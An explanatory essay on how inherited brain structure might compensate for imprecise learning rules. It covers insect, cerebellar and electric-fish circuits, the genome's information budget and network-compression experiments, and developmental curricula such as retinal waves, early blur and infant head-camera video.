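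A synapse between a Kenyon cell and an output neuron in the fly's mushroom body needs to register only whether the Kenyon cell was active and whether dopamine reached the synapse's compartment. It needs no copy of any forward weight, because inherited wiring sends each kind of dopamine signal to output neurons with a suitable effect on behaviour. A minimal model of this learning requires only two compartments of opposite value. But the dopamine neurons determine what kinds of lesson the fly can learn. It can learn that almost any smell predicts food, but it needs an inherited circuit that treats food as good.

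### The cerebellum

The cerebellum has a similar layout on a much larger scale. Mossy fibres bring in signals about the body and the world, and billions of granule cells mix them. The granule cells' axons, called parallel fibres, connect to Purkinje cells, whose output leaves the cerebellar cortex. In the classic theory, the mixing stage can stay fixed, and learning depends mostly on the synapses from parallel fibres onto Purkinje cells.

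The teaching signal arrives separately. Each Purkinje cell receives powerful input from one climbing fibre, which comes from the inferior olive, a structure in the brainstem. *Continual Learning in a Multi-Layer Network of an Electric Fish* (Muller, Zadina and colleagues, 2019) describes the long-standing hypothesis that mistakes activate the olive. For example, when an arm reaches too far, the climbing fibres fire and weaken the parallel-fibre synapses that were active just before. The next time the circumstances are the same, those Purkinje cells respond differently and the arm stops sooner.

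The $1/n$ penalty doesn't apply here, however many parallel fibres a Purkinje cell has. Its climbing fibre signals errors to it directly, so it doesn't have to detect its own influence in a reward shared with millions of other cells. But Purkinje cells act on muscles only through several further stages, so a climbing fibre is useful only if it signals an error that its own Purkinje cell can reduce. Several researchers have proposed that anatomy ensures this by matching the errors that Purkinje cells receive to the outputs they control.

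The mixing stage may also be less random than in the classic theory. An electron-microscope study, *Structured cerebellar connectivity supports resilient pattern separation*, found redundant and selective connections in both the input and output layers. In simulations, these made the circuit more resistant to noise while barely reducing how much it could represent. This slightly weakens Byrnes's argument that evolution can't have preset anything downstream of such a stage, though the benefit is general and doesn't include knowledge of any particular movement.

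### The electric fish

The elephantnose fish of Africa has a harder problem, because most of its learning happens in a middle layer. The fish finds prey by sensing faint electric fields in the water, but it produces electric pulses that swamp its sensors. A brain region called the electrosensory lobe learns to predict the effect of each pulse and subtract it, and can adjust within minutes when the pulse changes.

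The prediction starts from a copy of the motor command that triggers the pulse. Granule cells carry this copy to two layers of neurons. They form about 90% of their synapses on the middle layer of medium ganglion (MG) cells and the rest on the output cells, which the MG cells inhibit. The fish's own pulse excites some output cells and inhibits others, so they need opposite corrections. MG cells have no input like a climbing fibre to signal which correction their output cells need.

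An MG cell also seems to face a contradiction. If it learns to cancel the pulse in its own activity, it will have no correction left to send. Muller and colleagues found that it avoids this by producing two types of electrical spike. Broad spikes probably start in the dendrites, occur about once a second and drive learning. Narrow spikes start in the axon, occur about 50 times a second and carry the cell's output. The proposed mechanism works as follows:

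1. The pulse sends some sensory input, $I_{\text{broad}}$, that affects only broad spikes, and some, $I_{\text{both}}$, that affects both types.
2. Granule-cell synapses that are active just before a broad spike get weaker, and those active just after one get stronger. This continues until the rate of broad spikes is steady, at which point the granule-cell input $I_{\text{gran}}$ satisfies $I_{\text{both}} + I_{\text{broad}} + I_{\text{gran}} = C$, where $C$ is a constant.
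3. Narrow spikes receive everything except $I_{\text{broad}}$, so their input is now $I_{\text{both}} + I_{\text{gran}} = C - I_{\text{broad}}$. They transmit a mirror image of the sensory input that drove the learning.
4. MG cells whose broad spikes are suppressed by the pulse now fire more narrow spikes when it arrives. They connect to the output cells that the pulse excites, and inhibit them at the right moment. MG cells with the opposite response connect to the output cells that the pulse inhibits, and relieve that inhibition.

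Fixed wiring thus solves the credit assignment problem in the last step, because each cell's teaching input is matched to a target with the opposite effect. In terms of the two-layer network, the fish inherits feedback with the right sign for each hidden unit. Backpropagation supplies much more information, but the sign is enough when there are only two kinds of output cell.

The evidence for the wiring is good, though the samples were small. Muller and colleagues recorded from 14 MG cells and then traced their axons. The two broad-spike types separated perfectly by where their axons ended, but the cells' narrow-spike responses had no clear relation to where the axons ended. The team also used injected current to stop single output cells from learning during four minutes of training. The correction these cells acquired was not measurably smaller than usual, so much of it must have come from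 the middle layer. When only the output cell could learn, the correction was significantly smaller.

The wiring guarantees the direction of each correction but not its size. The MG cells contributed about 1 millivolt, while the average response to the pulse before learning was about 1.5 millivolts. The output cells' own plastic synapses may make up the difference. A more detailed wiring map, published in *Nature* in September 2026, suggests another way the circuit copes with imperfect learning. The circuit always pairs fast-learning cells with slow-learning ones, according to the Zuckerman Institute's *Electric Fish Keep From Blinding Themselves With These Brain Cells*. The fast cells are vulnerable to random noise, and the slow ones provide stability.

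### Teaching signals for each type of cell

Evolution could also leave most synapses plastic and fix the teaching signals instead. This would be useful in recurrent networks, whose neurons connect back to one another, because a neuron's activity can affect the error much later through long chains of other neurons. Exact credit assignment requires information about every weight along those chains. Liu, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Biologically-plausible backpropagation through arbitrary timespans via local neuromodulators*, replaced it with averages over types of cell:

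$$(W^s)_{jp} \approx (W^s)_{\alpha\beta}$$

The left side is the total influence of neuron $p$ on neuron $j$ through chains of $s$ connections. The right side is the average influence of neurons of $p$'s type, $\beta$, on those of $j$'s type, $\alpha$. In a network of 1,000 neurons, the exact influences take a million numbers for each chain length, while the averages for two cell types take four. Neuropeptides could carry the signals. They are small molecules that spread between neurons, and different cell types release and detect them.

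Liu and colleagues proved that, under certain statistical assumptions, such updates reduce the error on average. In simulations, their rule did better on memory tasks than earlier biologically plausible rules, which ignore long chains. It also worked when the type averages stayed fixed during learning, so evolution could in principle have set them. The simulations used simple models with two cell types, and nobody has shown that neuropeptides carry this information in a real brain.

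The signals may not need to be that specific. Barretto-Bittar, Levina and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion of neuromodulators for temporal credit assignment*, simulated networks with only 10% of the possible feedback connections. Letting each error signal spread to neighbouring neurons, whatever their type, improved learning on three tasks and brought the weight changes closer to the exact gradient. Learning was about as good when the researchers shuffled the neurons' positions, so that where a signal spread was unrelated to the network's wiring. If such diffuse chemical signals are enough, evolution has less to specify. However, the benefit largely disappeared when feedback connections were plentiful.

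### From fixed circuits to general learning

Evolution could prepare the fly and the fish for their problems because the form of each problem never changes. A fly's ancestors had not met every smell, but they always needed to know whether a smell meant food or danger. The fish's pulse varies, but the fish always has to subtract it. People often have to learn things that are new in form as well as content, such as algebra.

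A fixed circuit can still be fairly general. The review *Prediction signals in the cerebellum* describes evidence that the cerebellum makes predictions about movement, reward and other matters, though its structure is almost the same throughout. The same circuit can apparently learn many things if it receives different inputs and teaching signals. But a circuit with one trainable layer can only combine the features its fixed layers provide. That limit reduced accuracy in Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar's photograph task, even though the outer loop had prepared the fixed layers for similar pictures.

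The human cortex has many plastic layers, and Muller and colleagues think it probably needs a more complex scheme than the fish's. That scheme can't be trial perturbation with a single reward, because a brain with at least $10^{14}$ synapses would need about that many trials to match one step along the exact gradient. At one trial per second, it has time for only $10^9$ before its peak. Perturbing the brain's nearly $10^{11}$ neurons instead would still leave it about 100 times short of a single step. Real tasks are easier than the worst case, but Inoue's network beat the formula by a factor of only about 25.

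The cortex could get around this by making few synapses plastic at any one time. *Cholinergic modulation enables scalable action selection learning* describes a model of the striatum in which a brief pause in a local chemical signal marks the channel that produced the latest action. Dopamine reaches every channel but changes synapses only in the marked one. Few synapses can therefore change on each trial, but the others can still change on later trials. This works because the brain can tell which channel produced an action. Identifying which neurons deep in the visual system were responsible is much harder.

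Another possibility is to use the crude signal only to train a better one. Lansdell, Prakash and Kording (2019), in *Learning to Solve the Credit Assignment Problem*, used node perturbation to adjust a network's feedback weights, which then taught the forward weights. On the small images of CIFAR-10, this reached 74.8% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for backpropagation and 72.4% for fixed random feedback. On CIFAR-100, it was less than one percentage point better than random feedback. Greedy, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment*, propose that feedback to particular cell types guides learning across several cortical areas, and report that their model learns complex image recognition. In schemes like these, inherited structure helps the brain produce a good error signal rather than compensate for a bad one.

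A small number of plastic synapses may still be enough for much of what adults learn. When someone learns to drive, for example, a crude learning signal may only have to train a thin layer of new connections on top of their existing visual system. But childhood experience helped build that visual system, and whatever learning rule was involved had to train many layers at once.

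## How much the genome can specify

The genome has to encode any inherited wiring, but it is far too small to list the brain's synapses. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds at most $6 \times 10^9$ bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses. Even if the genome encoded nothing else, it would have only one bit for every 17,000 to 170,000 synapses.

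A list of the brain's connections would need much more than one bit per synapse. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, so it takes about 36 bits to name the neuron at the far end of a connection. At that rate, listing $10^{14}$ synapses takes 450 terabytes, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, without recording the strength of each synapse. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates 260 terabytes for the cortex alone.

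A genome has room to specify every connection in a small enough nervous system. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of every possible connection has about 91,000 entries, and the worm's genome of $10^8$ base pairs has room for about 2,000 copies of that table. The human genome is only about 30 times larger than the worm's, but the human brain has nearly 300 million times as many neurons.

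The genome also has to build the rest of the body. It contains roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, according to *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024), and Marblestone pointed out to Patel that much of the genome is needed just for a working cell, something people share with yeast. When Patel asked how many bases it takes to wire the innate circuits, Marblestone had no estimate. If a tenth of the genome were for the brain's wiring, that would be 75 megabytes.

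So the genome must hold rules that generate connections. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size, and other rules connect neurons according to the molecules on their surfaces. But Shuvaev and colleagues note that such simple rules tend to produce repeating patterns, like those in the retina, and it is hard to see how they could produce a spider's ability to build a web. The compensation view therefore depends on whether a short set of rules can generate a network that already does something specific.

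### Compressing a trained network

Shuvaev and colleagues tested this with two kinds of artificial network. A large network does the task. A much smaller one, which plays the part of the genome, generates the large one's weights. Each neuron $i$ in the large network has a label $\mathbf{b}_i$, a short string of zeros and ones that stands in for the molecular tags on a real neuron. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them:

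$$w_{ij} = g(\mathbf{b}_i, \mathbf{b}_j)$$

Running the small network on every pair of neurons builds the large network's whole weight matrix. A label needs only about $\log_2 N$ binary digits to distinguish $N$ neurons, so the smallest possible "genome" grows very slowly as the large network grows.

For handwritten digits, the training procedure was:

1. Start the large network with random weights and train it briefly by backpropagation, on 10,000 images.
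2. Train the small network to predict the large network's weights from the neurons' labels.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the small network's predictions.
4. Repeat 500 times.

At the end, the small network generates a new large network, which the researchers test without further learning. Deeper networks could not learn from the poor weights that an untrained small network produces, so the researchers mixed in the generated weights gradually for those networks. The table shows the percentage of new images that the generated networks classified correctly, where guessing would score 10%.

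| Images | Numbers in the large network | Numbers in the small networks | Compression | Before any learning | Large network, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,973 | 322× | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 613 | 1,038× | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 92× | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 3,798 | 361× | 56% | 89% |

This shows that a short description can generate a network that works before any training, at least on small tasks. A brain would need far more compression. At one bit per synapse, the human genome would have to compress the brain's wiring by a factor of at least 17,000. Some of the compression was also easy because these networks have many more weights than their tasks require. Earlier work showed that engineers can often delete 90% of a network's weights with almost no loss of performance.

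The method also worked on two video games. In BeamRider, a network compressed about 3,500-fold played nearly as well from the first episode as a trained one, though training had only doubled an untrained network's score, so there was little improvement for compression to preserve. A third task was to make a simulated cheetah run as fast as possible. Uncompressed networks often found odd solutions, such as sliding along on their backs, while networks compressed 4.9-fold learned only to run normally. When gravity was then raised by 50%, the compressed networks did badly at first but adapted much faster than the uncompressed ones, which had to unlearn their odd ways of moving.

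### What the compressed weights were good for

Inherited brain structure can give an animal a useful start, but the compensation view also requires that structure to help with learning. The results on whether it does are mixed.

The compressed networks did not learn faster than random ones, although Shuvaev and colleagues had expected them to. On CIFAR-10, a compressed network started further along the same learning curve as a random network. The researchers also shuffled the weights generated for the digit task, which destroyed the wiring but kept the mixture of strong and weak connections. The shuffled network started at chance but learned much faster than an ordinary random one. Part of the compressed network's advantage therefore came from the overall spread of its weights, which takes very few numbers to specify.

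Transfer to new tasks depended on what the networks had learned first. A network that started with weights from the digit task learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started with random weights, but weights from CIFAR-10 cut the training needed to recognise photographs of house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one. On the house-number task, the compressed weights did as well as the full set with 92 times fewer parameters.

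The benefit came from the early layers. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes and the uncompressed version after 4.8. The compressed version also learned faster when they transferred the first two layers. Compression had apparently discarded details specific to CIFAR-10 and kept features useful for many kinds of pictures. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights. This matches the distinction between strong and correct biases, since the last layers were strongly biased towards the wrong categories.

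None of this tests whether a compressed start can make up for a crude learning rule, because both networks learned by backpropagation. The procedure also passes what the large network learns back to the small one, but a real brain can't pass what it learns back to the genome. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the net effect is similar to natural selection.

### Rules for cell types, growing brains and repeated modules

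Real development is also partly random, but the method above gives every pair of neurons a fixed weight. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (Lachi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a model genome that specifies only the probability that a neuron of one type connects to a neuron of another. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), which reviews both methods, the random version performs better than the fixed one at high compression, particularly in larger networks.

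*Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes a different approach, which uses rules for how a few genes interact. With $n$ neurons and $g$ genes, it needs about $2ng + g^2$ numbers instead of $n^2$. For 1,000 neurons and ten genes, that is 20,100 instead of a million. The total still grows in proportion to the number of neurons, and a genome can't store that many numbers for 86 billion neurons, so it would need further rules for which neurons express which genes. The same overview reports that Stöckl, Lang and Maass used an evolutionary search to find connection probabilities between cell types that gave networks of spiking neurons some ability to compute and control movement without learning.

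Hamidi and colleagues compressed only one part of a network, the connections between its modules. Their main task was parity, in which the network reads a string of zeros and ones and reports whether the last few digits contain an odd or even number of ones. The network starts with one small module that handles two digits. Each time it succeeds, it gains a copy of that module and has to handle one more digit. Copying worked for the wiring inside each module but not for the connections between modules, so a small network of three 16-unit layers learned to generate those.

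With modules of 80 neurons, a network that handles 40 digits has about 240,000 connections between modules. Direct training must learn each one separately, and their number rises with every digit. The generating network's parameter count barely changed as the task got harder. The generated connections also had a much simpler structure, and when modules had fewer than 60 neurons, they withstood random disturbances better than directly trained connections.

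This is a clear case of a fixed amount of inherited information supporting an increasingly difficult skill. But parity is an unusually favourable task, because each extra digit only requires repeating the same operation. The generating network had evidently captured that repetition, since the connections it produced hardly changed from one module to the next. It is much less clear how many human skills have such a repetitive structure. The generating networks also depended heavily on their own starting weights, and some were slow to start learning.

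Nearly all of these experiments found the compressed description using gradients, which evolution can't use. *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (Fehrman, Morra and Naumann, 2026) used evolutionary search instead. Its generator takes the positions of two neurons and the animal's age, and returns the connection between them. The simulated animals it wired had to follow moving stripes or swim towards a light, and their brains grew from 80 to 164 central neurons, or from 20 to 296 in a second design. Generators evolved at a single age generally failed at other ages, but those evolved at three ages often worked at all the ages in between, so one compact rule can keep a simulated animal competent as its brain grows. However, the networks are tiny, and the researchers specified when each neuron appeared and where it went, which a real genome also has to encode.

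### What cell types reveal about the genome's budget

Marblestone says that most of the genome's limited wiring information goes to the reward circuits and reflexes beneath the cortex. Even these take little information to specify. At 80 characters each, the thousand lines of code in Patel's comparison come to 80 kilobytes, or about 0.01% of the genome. The cortex needs little too, because its design repeats. As Marblestone told Patel, the code for an eight-layer artificial network is hardly longer than the code for a three-layer one.

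Cell types matter because a circuit that works without learning needs particular neurons to connect to each other. Marblestone thinks they most likely do this by carrying matching surface molecules, which makes them distinct cell types. A region with many innate circuits should therefore have many cell types, while a region that learns its connections can work with few.

Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, counted them in the adult mouse brain. They measured which genes were active in about 4 million cells and sorted the cells into 5,322 clusters, of which 5,205 were neurons. The neurons fall into six broad groups, which overlap slightly:

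| Group of neurons | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Excitatory neurons of the cortex, hippocampus and olfactory areas | 517 |
| Inhibitory neurons of those areas, and of the striatum and nearby structures | 1,051 |
| Hypothalamus and extended amygdala | 1,404 |
| Excitatory neurons of the thalamus and epithalamus | 148 |
| Excitatory, serotonin and dopamine neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain | 1,431 |
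| Inhibitory neurons of the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum | 1,040 |

The count for the hypothalamus and its neighbours is nearly three times that for the excitatory neurons of the cortex, hippocampus and olfactory areas combined, though the cortex is far bigger. A second atlas, from the laboratories that Marblestone cites, shows a similar pattern. Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, found 4,998 clusters, with the greatest diversity in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus and then two parts of the hindbrain. *Cluster replicability in single-cell and single-nucleus atlases of the mouse brain* compared the two atlases and found that the number of clusters per region correlated at 0.91, so the pattern doesn't depend on one laboratory's methods.

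The counts support Marblestone's picture, but several things weaken the inference from cell types to information. The thalamus also lies beneath the cortex and has few types, so the contrast is between particular regions rather than between the cortex and everything below it. Yao and colleagues found that the more numerous types in the lower parts of the brain are more closely related to one another than those in the upper parts. Specifying a second, closely related type may take little extra information, so a threefold difference in clusters could be a much smaller difference in bits. Many hindbrain types also presumably serve breathing, swallowing and posture, which are innate but have nothing to do with teaching the cortex.

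Still, the genome seems to have room to specify wiring by cell type. A table with a connection probability for every ordered pair of 5,322 types has about 28 million entries. At one byte each, it would take up 28 megabytes, or about 4% of the human genome. Most pairs never come into contact, so the real table would be much smaller, although the genome must also specify how each type forms and where it goes. Such a table could specify detailed innate circuits among types, but it couldn't distinguish one cortical neuron from thousands of others of the same type.

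### Few priors, or general ones

The genome's small size can be read as evidence that people inherit very little and must learn nearly everything, which favours the strong-learner view. A child who took in only 200 useful bits per second would, within a year, take in as much information as the entire genome holds. Marblestone also notes that a tiny number of genes account for the difference between humans and chimpanzees, including both the social instincts and the changes to the cortex, so evolution can't have added much detailed knowledge on the way to a brain that can learn algebra.

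The other reading is that the priors are short because they are general, and that general priors can be worth a great deal of data. A standard result in learning theory gives a sense of the exchange rate. Suppose a learner has to find the right rule among $H$ candidates, and picks any rule that fits all its examples. To have an error rate below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1 - \delta$, it is enough to see

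$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln H + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples. One inherited bit that correctly rules out half of the candidates reduces $\ln H$ by 0.69. For an error rate of 1%, that saves 69 examples. A megabyte of such bits would save about 550 million, which is more than all the words a keen reader has met by the age of 20, on Frank's estimate. Real learners often need far fewer examples than the formula guarantees, and evolution's bits won't all be correct or independent, so this is an optimistic figure. But it shows that 75 or even 7.5 megabytes is not obviously a small inheritance.

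Convolutional networks, the standard design for recognising images, are a practical example. They assume that nearby pixels belong together and that a feature useful in one part of a picture is useful everywhere. Each unit takes input from a small patch through a filter it shares with other units, so a filter of three by three pixels has nine weights per input channel however large the picture is. Shuvaev and colleagues' nine-layer convolutional network reached 89% on CIFAR-10, while the fully connected networks that Cheon and colleagues trained by backpropagation never passed 54%. Depth and other design choices explain some of that gap, but a large part of it probably comes from the two assumptions, which can be stated in a sentence.

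Both readings imply that whatever people inherit for school subjects is general. They differ over how much of human learning ability that inheritance explains, and we can't settle this from the size of the genome. The genome's size does rule out one version of the compensation view, in which evolution presets the cortex's individual synapses so precisely that a crude learning rule has to change them only a little. Evolution could still compensate through innate brainstem circuits, matched feedback between cell types, or well-chosen rewards.

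### A short message can be expensive to find

It is tempting to conclude that if the brain's priors fit into a few megabytes, engineers could acquire them cheaply. But the length of a description and the cost of finding it are different quantities. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* illustrates this with a tree that branches in two at every step. Reaching one particular leaf takes 20 left-or-right choices, so 20 bits are enough to record the route. The cost of discovering that route depends on the feedback:

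- If the searcher learns only whether the final leaf is correct, it may have to try all $2^{20}$ routes, which is about a million.
- If four waypoints along the way confirm that it is on course, it has five short searches of at most 16 routes each, or 80 in total.
- If every branch carries a reliable signal, it needs only 20 steps.

When each trial returns only a yes or a no, finding a particular string of $N$ bits takes at least $N$ trials in the worst case and may take $2^N$. For a 20-bit string, that is between 20 trials and about a million. For a genome of several billion bits, the range is so wide that the genome's size is almost no guide to how much computation evolution used. Cotra's rough total for evolution, $10^{41}$ operations, is more than $10^{31}$ for each bit in the human genome. One method in the same forecast uses the genome's size as a stand-in for a model's number of parameters,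 which also leaves open how much computation it takes to set them.

Compression can increase the compute needed for the search. In Shuvaev and colleagues' experiment, ordinary training brought the uncompressed digit network to 98% accuracy after about 20 passes through the images. Finding the small network that generates a version with 94% accuracy took 500 rounds of 10,000 images, or about 83 passes, plus the training of the small network. The corresponding figure for CIFAR-10 was 5,000 passes. Once found, the small network takes little compute to reuse, because each new network it generates starts with the ability already in place, as a newborn animal does.

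How well animals learn within a lifetime also affects how much searching evolution has to do. Under the Baldwin effect, an animal that is born nearly able to do something and learns the rest quickly has an advantage over one that never manages it. Selection can then reward genomes that are only partly right, and over many generations the ability may become innate. If so, a cruder learning rule would have made good priors harder for evolution to find. Yet the view that evolved structure compensates for imprecise learning requires evolution to have found its best priors for the brains whose learning helped it least.

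## Activity before birth and the order of early experience

A developmental schedule can act as a prior, and it takes up very little of the genome. Suppose the brain has 100 areas, and for each one the genome uses one byte to record when the area becomes easy for experience to change and another to record when it becomes hard to change again. The whole schedule takes 200 bytes, compared with about 28 megabytes for a table of connection probabilities between cell types. The genes that carry out the schedule need more space, but they don't have to encode anything about faces or grammar, because the schedule controls what the brain learns first and the content comes from experience.

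The order of experience matters because some effects of early experience are permanent. For example, according to *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, adults can learn a new language, but people who don't hear it during an early critical period permanently lose the ability to distinguish some of its speech sounds.

Evidence that a timetable helps learning is not enough for the compensation view. If a timetable halves the number of training steps for both backpropagation and an approximate rule, the approximate rule is still just as many times slower. Let $N$ be the number of steps a rule needs to reach some level of performance. The timetable makes up for weak credit assignment only if

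$$\frac{N_{\text{approx}}\ \text{without timetable}}{N_{\text{approx}}\ \text{with timetable}} \;>\; \frac{N_{\text{exact}}\ \text{without timetable}}{N_{\text{exact}}\ \text{with timetable}}$$

If the two sides are equal, the timetable is a general aid to learning, and engineers can use it too.

### Waves before sight

The developing retina produces its own activity before the eyes can see. Amacrine cells, a type of retinal neuron, fire spontaneously and excite their neighbours, which excite theirs. Each cell then goes quiet for a while, so the activity sweeps across the retina as a wave.

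These retinal waves help to wire the eye to the brain. Axons from the retina have to form an orderly map, in which neighbouring points on the retina connect to neighbouring points in the brain. Molecular signals bring the axons to roughly the right place. The waves can then refine the map, because neighbouring cells fire at nearly the same time and distant cells usually don't. If synapses strengthen when the neurons at both ends are active together, a neuron in the brain will tend to keep inputs from neighbouring retinal cells and lose stray ones. *Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry* (Ligeralde, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which mice needed patterned retinal activity to form precise maps in the visual cortex.

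This kind of wiring needs no error signal, so inherited structure replaces credit assignment altogether. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers Self-Organize Like Newborn Visual Systems When Trained in Prenatal Worlds*, describe two earlier simulations that support this idea. In one, a simple statistical algorithm developed edge detectors from simulated waves. In the other, Raghavan and Thomson grew a network with an orderly map from a single cell, using waves and a local rule in which each synapse changes according to when the neurons at its two ends fire. But maps and edge detectors belong to the early stages of vision. Recognising objects takes many more layers, and credit assignment is hard in those layers.

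The timing of input may matter as well as its pattern. People born very prematurely have higher rates of poor visual acuity that eye problems don't explain. *An early phase of instructive plasticity* raises the possibility that some kinds of visual experience disrupt the initial wiring of a premature cortex, though brain damage may also contribute.

### Networks trained on waves

Ligeralde and colleagues tested whether waves could also prepare a deep network for seeing. They filmed about 60,000 frames of waves in four retinas from young mice and simulated another 237,000. They then trained an 18-layer image network to respond similarly to consecutive frames of one wave and differently to frames from other waves. To test what the network could do at the equivalent of eye opening, they added an output layer and trained only that layer on 50,000 labelled pictures. They compared this network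 with an untrained one and with networks trained on films in which they had scrambled the pixels, the order of the frames, or both.

The networks trained on intact waves did best on all three tests, but they gained much only in recognising ten pictures that the researchers had shifted by up to 16 pixels, half the width of the picture. They gained slightly in recognising recoloured pictures and in sorting CIFAR-10 photographs into categories. Networks trained on waves with the frames in scrambled order did worse on shifted pictures than networks with no training at all. The networks apparently learned from the intact waves that a thing remains the same when it moves, which is a useful and very general prior, but learned almost nothing about what kinds of things there are.

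In *ReWaRD* (2023), Cappell, Stoll and colleagues found larger gains in a 50-layer network. They simulated waves with 4,096 combinations of settings, such as speed and size, and trained the network to identify which combination had produced each image. They then trained all the weights further on real pictures, trying two learning rates for ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of test pictures that the networks classified correctly.

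| Training before the real pictures | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, lower rate | ImageNet, higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 | 68.2 | 72.4 |
| Simulated waves | 72.3 | 71.0 | 71.8 |
| Computer-generated fractals | 71.2 | not given | 71.7 |
| ImageNet photographs | 79.5 | not applicable | not applicable |

The 12-point gain on CIFAR-100 is large, but fractals gave nearly the same gain, so the benefit doesn't depend much on using waves in particular. On ImageNet, which has more than a million training pictures, the advantage disappeared at the learning rate that suited the network without pretraining. Pretraining on artificial patterns therefore seems to help most when real data are scarce. It also takes a lot of computation. The network was trained on about 6.6 million wave images 90 times, or nearly 600 million presentations, before it was trained on any real pictures.

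Both teams used convolutional networks, which are built to treat nearby pixels as related. Pandey and colleagues used transformers, the design behind most language models, and removed the convolutional layers that often prepare their input. The three models had four, five or six layers and 23 to 36 million weights. They trained on up to 160,000 frames of waves simulated with settings for chicks. At the frame rate used, that is about four and a half hours of activity, which was repeated 100 times during training. The only training objective was to respond similarly to frames within 300 milliseconds of each other.

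The trained models developed three features of newborn visual systems that the untrained ones lacked. Their early layers became sensitive to the angle of lines, their later layers grouped objects by shape instead of colour, and units in successive layers responded to larger and larger parts of the image. More wave images made all three effects stronger. None appeared when the researchers scrambled the order of the frames.

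Pandey and colleagues go too far in concluding that it is "unnecessary to postulate a central role for genes" in organising the visual system. The simulator's settings come from recordings of real retinas, and in an animal, genes build the retina, start the waves at the right time and supply the learning rule. The experiment is better evidence that genes can organise vision indirectly, by producing suitable training data. It also doesn't show that the organisation is useful, because the researchers did not test whether the prepared transformers learned faster from real images.

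All three teams trained their networks with exact gradients. The waves therefore taught something to learners whose credit assignment was already good.

### Blurred and colourless beginnings

Newborns see a blurred world with little colour, and their vision sharpens over months. Vogelsang, Vogelsang and Sinha (2025) argue in *Computationally Probing the Role of Time‐Limited Neuronal Plasticity in Early Visual Development* that this poor early vision is useful. A learner that can't see fine detail has to rely on larger patterns, and may keep relying on them when its vision improves. The poor vision may instead be just a limitation of immature eyes and brains.

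The researchers trained four groups of AlexNet, an eight-layer image network, on ImageNet. One group saw blurred pictures for 50 passes through the data and then sharp ones for 50. Another saw them in the reverse order, and the other two saw only blurred or only sharp pictures for all 100 passes. Networks trained only on sharp pictures did badly on blurred ones, and vice versa. Those that went from blurred to sharp did best across both kinds, while those that went from sharp to blurred had no such advantage. The researchers found the same pattern, but stronger, when they replaced the blurred pictures with grey ones.

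However, engineers can improve on a baby's order of experience. Networks that saw blurred and sharp pictures mixed together throughout training became even better at recognising objects under blur, according to several earlier studies that Vogelsang and colleagues cite. Mixing stops the network from forgetting what it learned from blurred pictures. Starting with blur may even do harm. *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima* (2019) compared five schedules, including a mixed one, and concluded that starting with blur leads networks to settle on poor solutions.

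The benefit may lie more in which cues networks rely on than in how accurate they are. Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2025), in *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, combined the two limitations by training networks on blurred grey pictures and then on sharp coloured ones. When shown pictures with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with the texture of elephant skin, these networks chose the shape, as people do, much more often than networks without the baby-like start. Removing less than a quarter of their first-layer filters, those least sensitive to colour, eliminated this preference.

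In *Training with degraded data for debiased representation in neural networks*, Cheon and Paik (2025) trained networks on images with a misleading shortcut, such as handwritten digits whose colour usually reveals the answer. Networks that started with grey, blurred images did about as well as ordinary ones when the shortcut worked and much better when it didn't. A network that gets no colour at first has to learn shapes. Starting this way therefore acts as a prior that colour matters less than shape, and evolution could produce it very easily. Cheon and Paik extend the argument to people in *Gradual sensory maturation promotes abstract representation learning*, which reports that human volunteers and networks with a gradual start resist misleading cues in similar ways.

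Children born blind who gain sight later skip the blurred phase, and they often have lasting trouble with tasks such as recognising faces. This suggests that the blurred phase may help, but these children also went months or years without visual experience, which could cause the same trouble.

### The views infants make for themselves

Infants' bodies also determine what they see. Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Cusack (2020), in *The Next Big Thing(s) in Unsupervised Machine Learning*, point out that a newborn sees mainly what its carers bring into view, while a crawling baby sees a lot of floor. Studies with head-mounted cameras found that infants see fewer faces and more hands as they get older. In the first year they see only a few different faces, usually close up. By setting when a baby can sit, crawl and walk, the genome also sets the order of its visual experience.

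Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues (2023), in *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos*, tested whether this order matters. They used 123 hours of head-camera video from 29 infants in three age groups: 2 to 4 months, 6 to 8 months and 10 to 12 months. Their main model learned without labels, by filling in hidden parts of short clips. They trained it in three equal stages, varying only the order of the videos, and tested how well a simple classifier could use its features to recognise actions and the movements of objects.

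Models trained on the infant videos from youngest to oldest did best, and those trained in the reverse order did worst, although both used the same three sets. Models trained on a random mixture of ages, or on adult video first, also did worse than those trained in the natural order. The youngest infants' video seems to help because it changes slowly and contains few edges. When the researchers chose frames so that the age groups matched in both respects, the difference between the natural and reversed orders shrank greatly.

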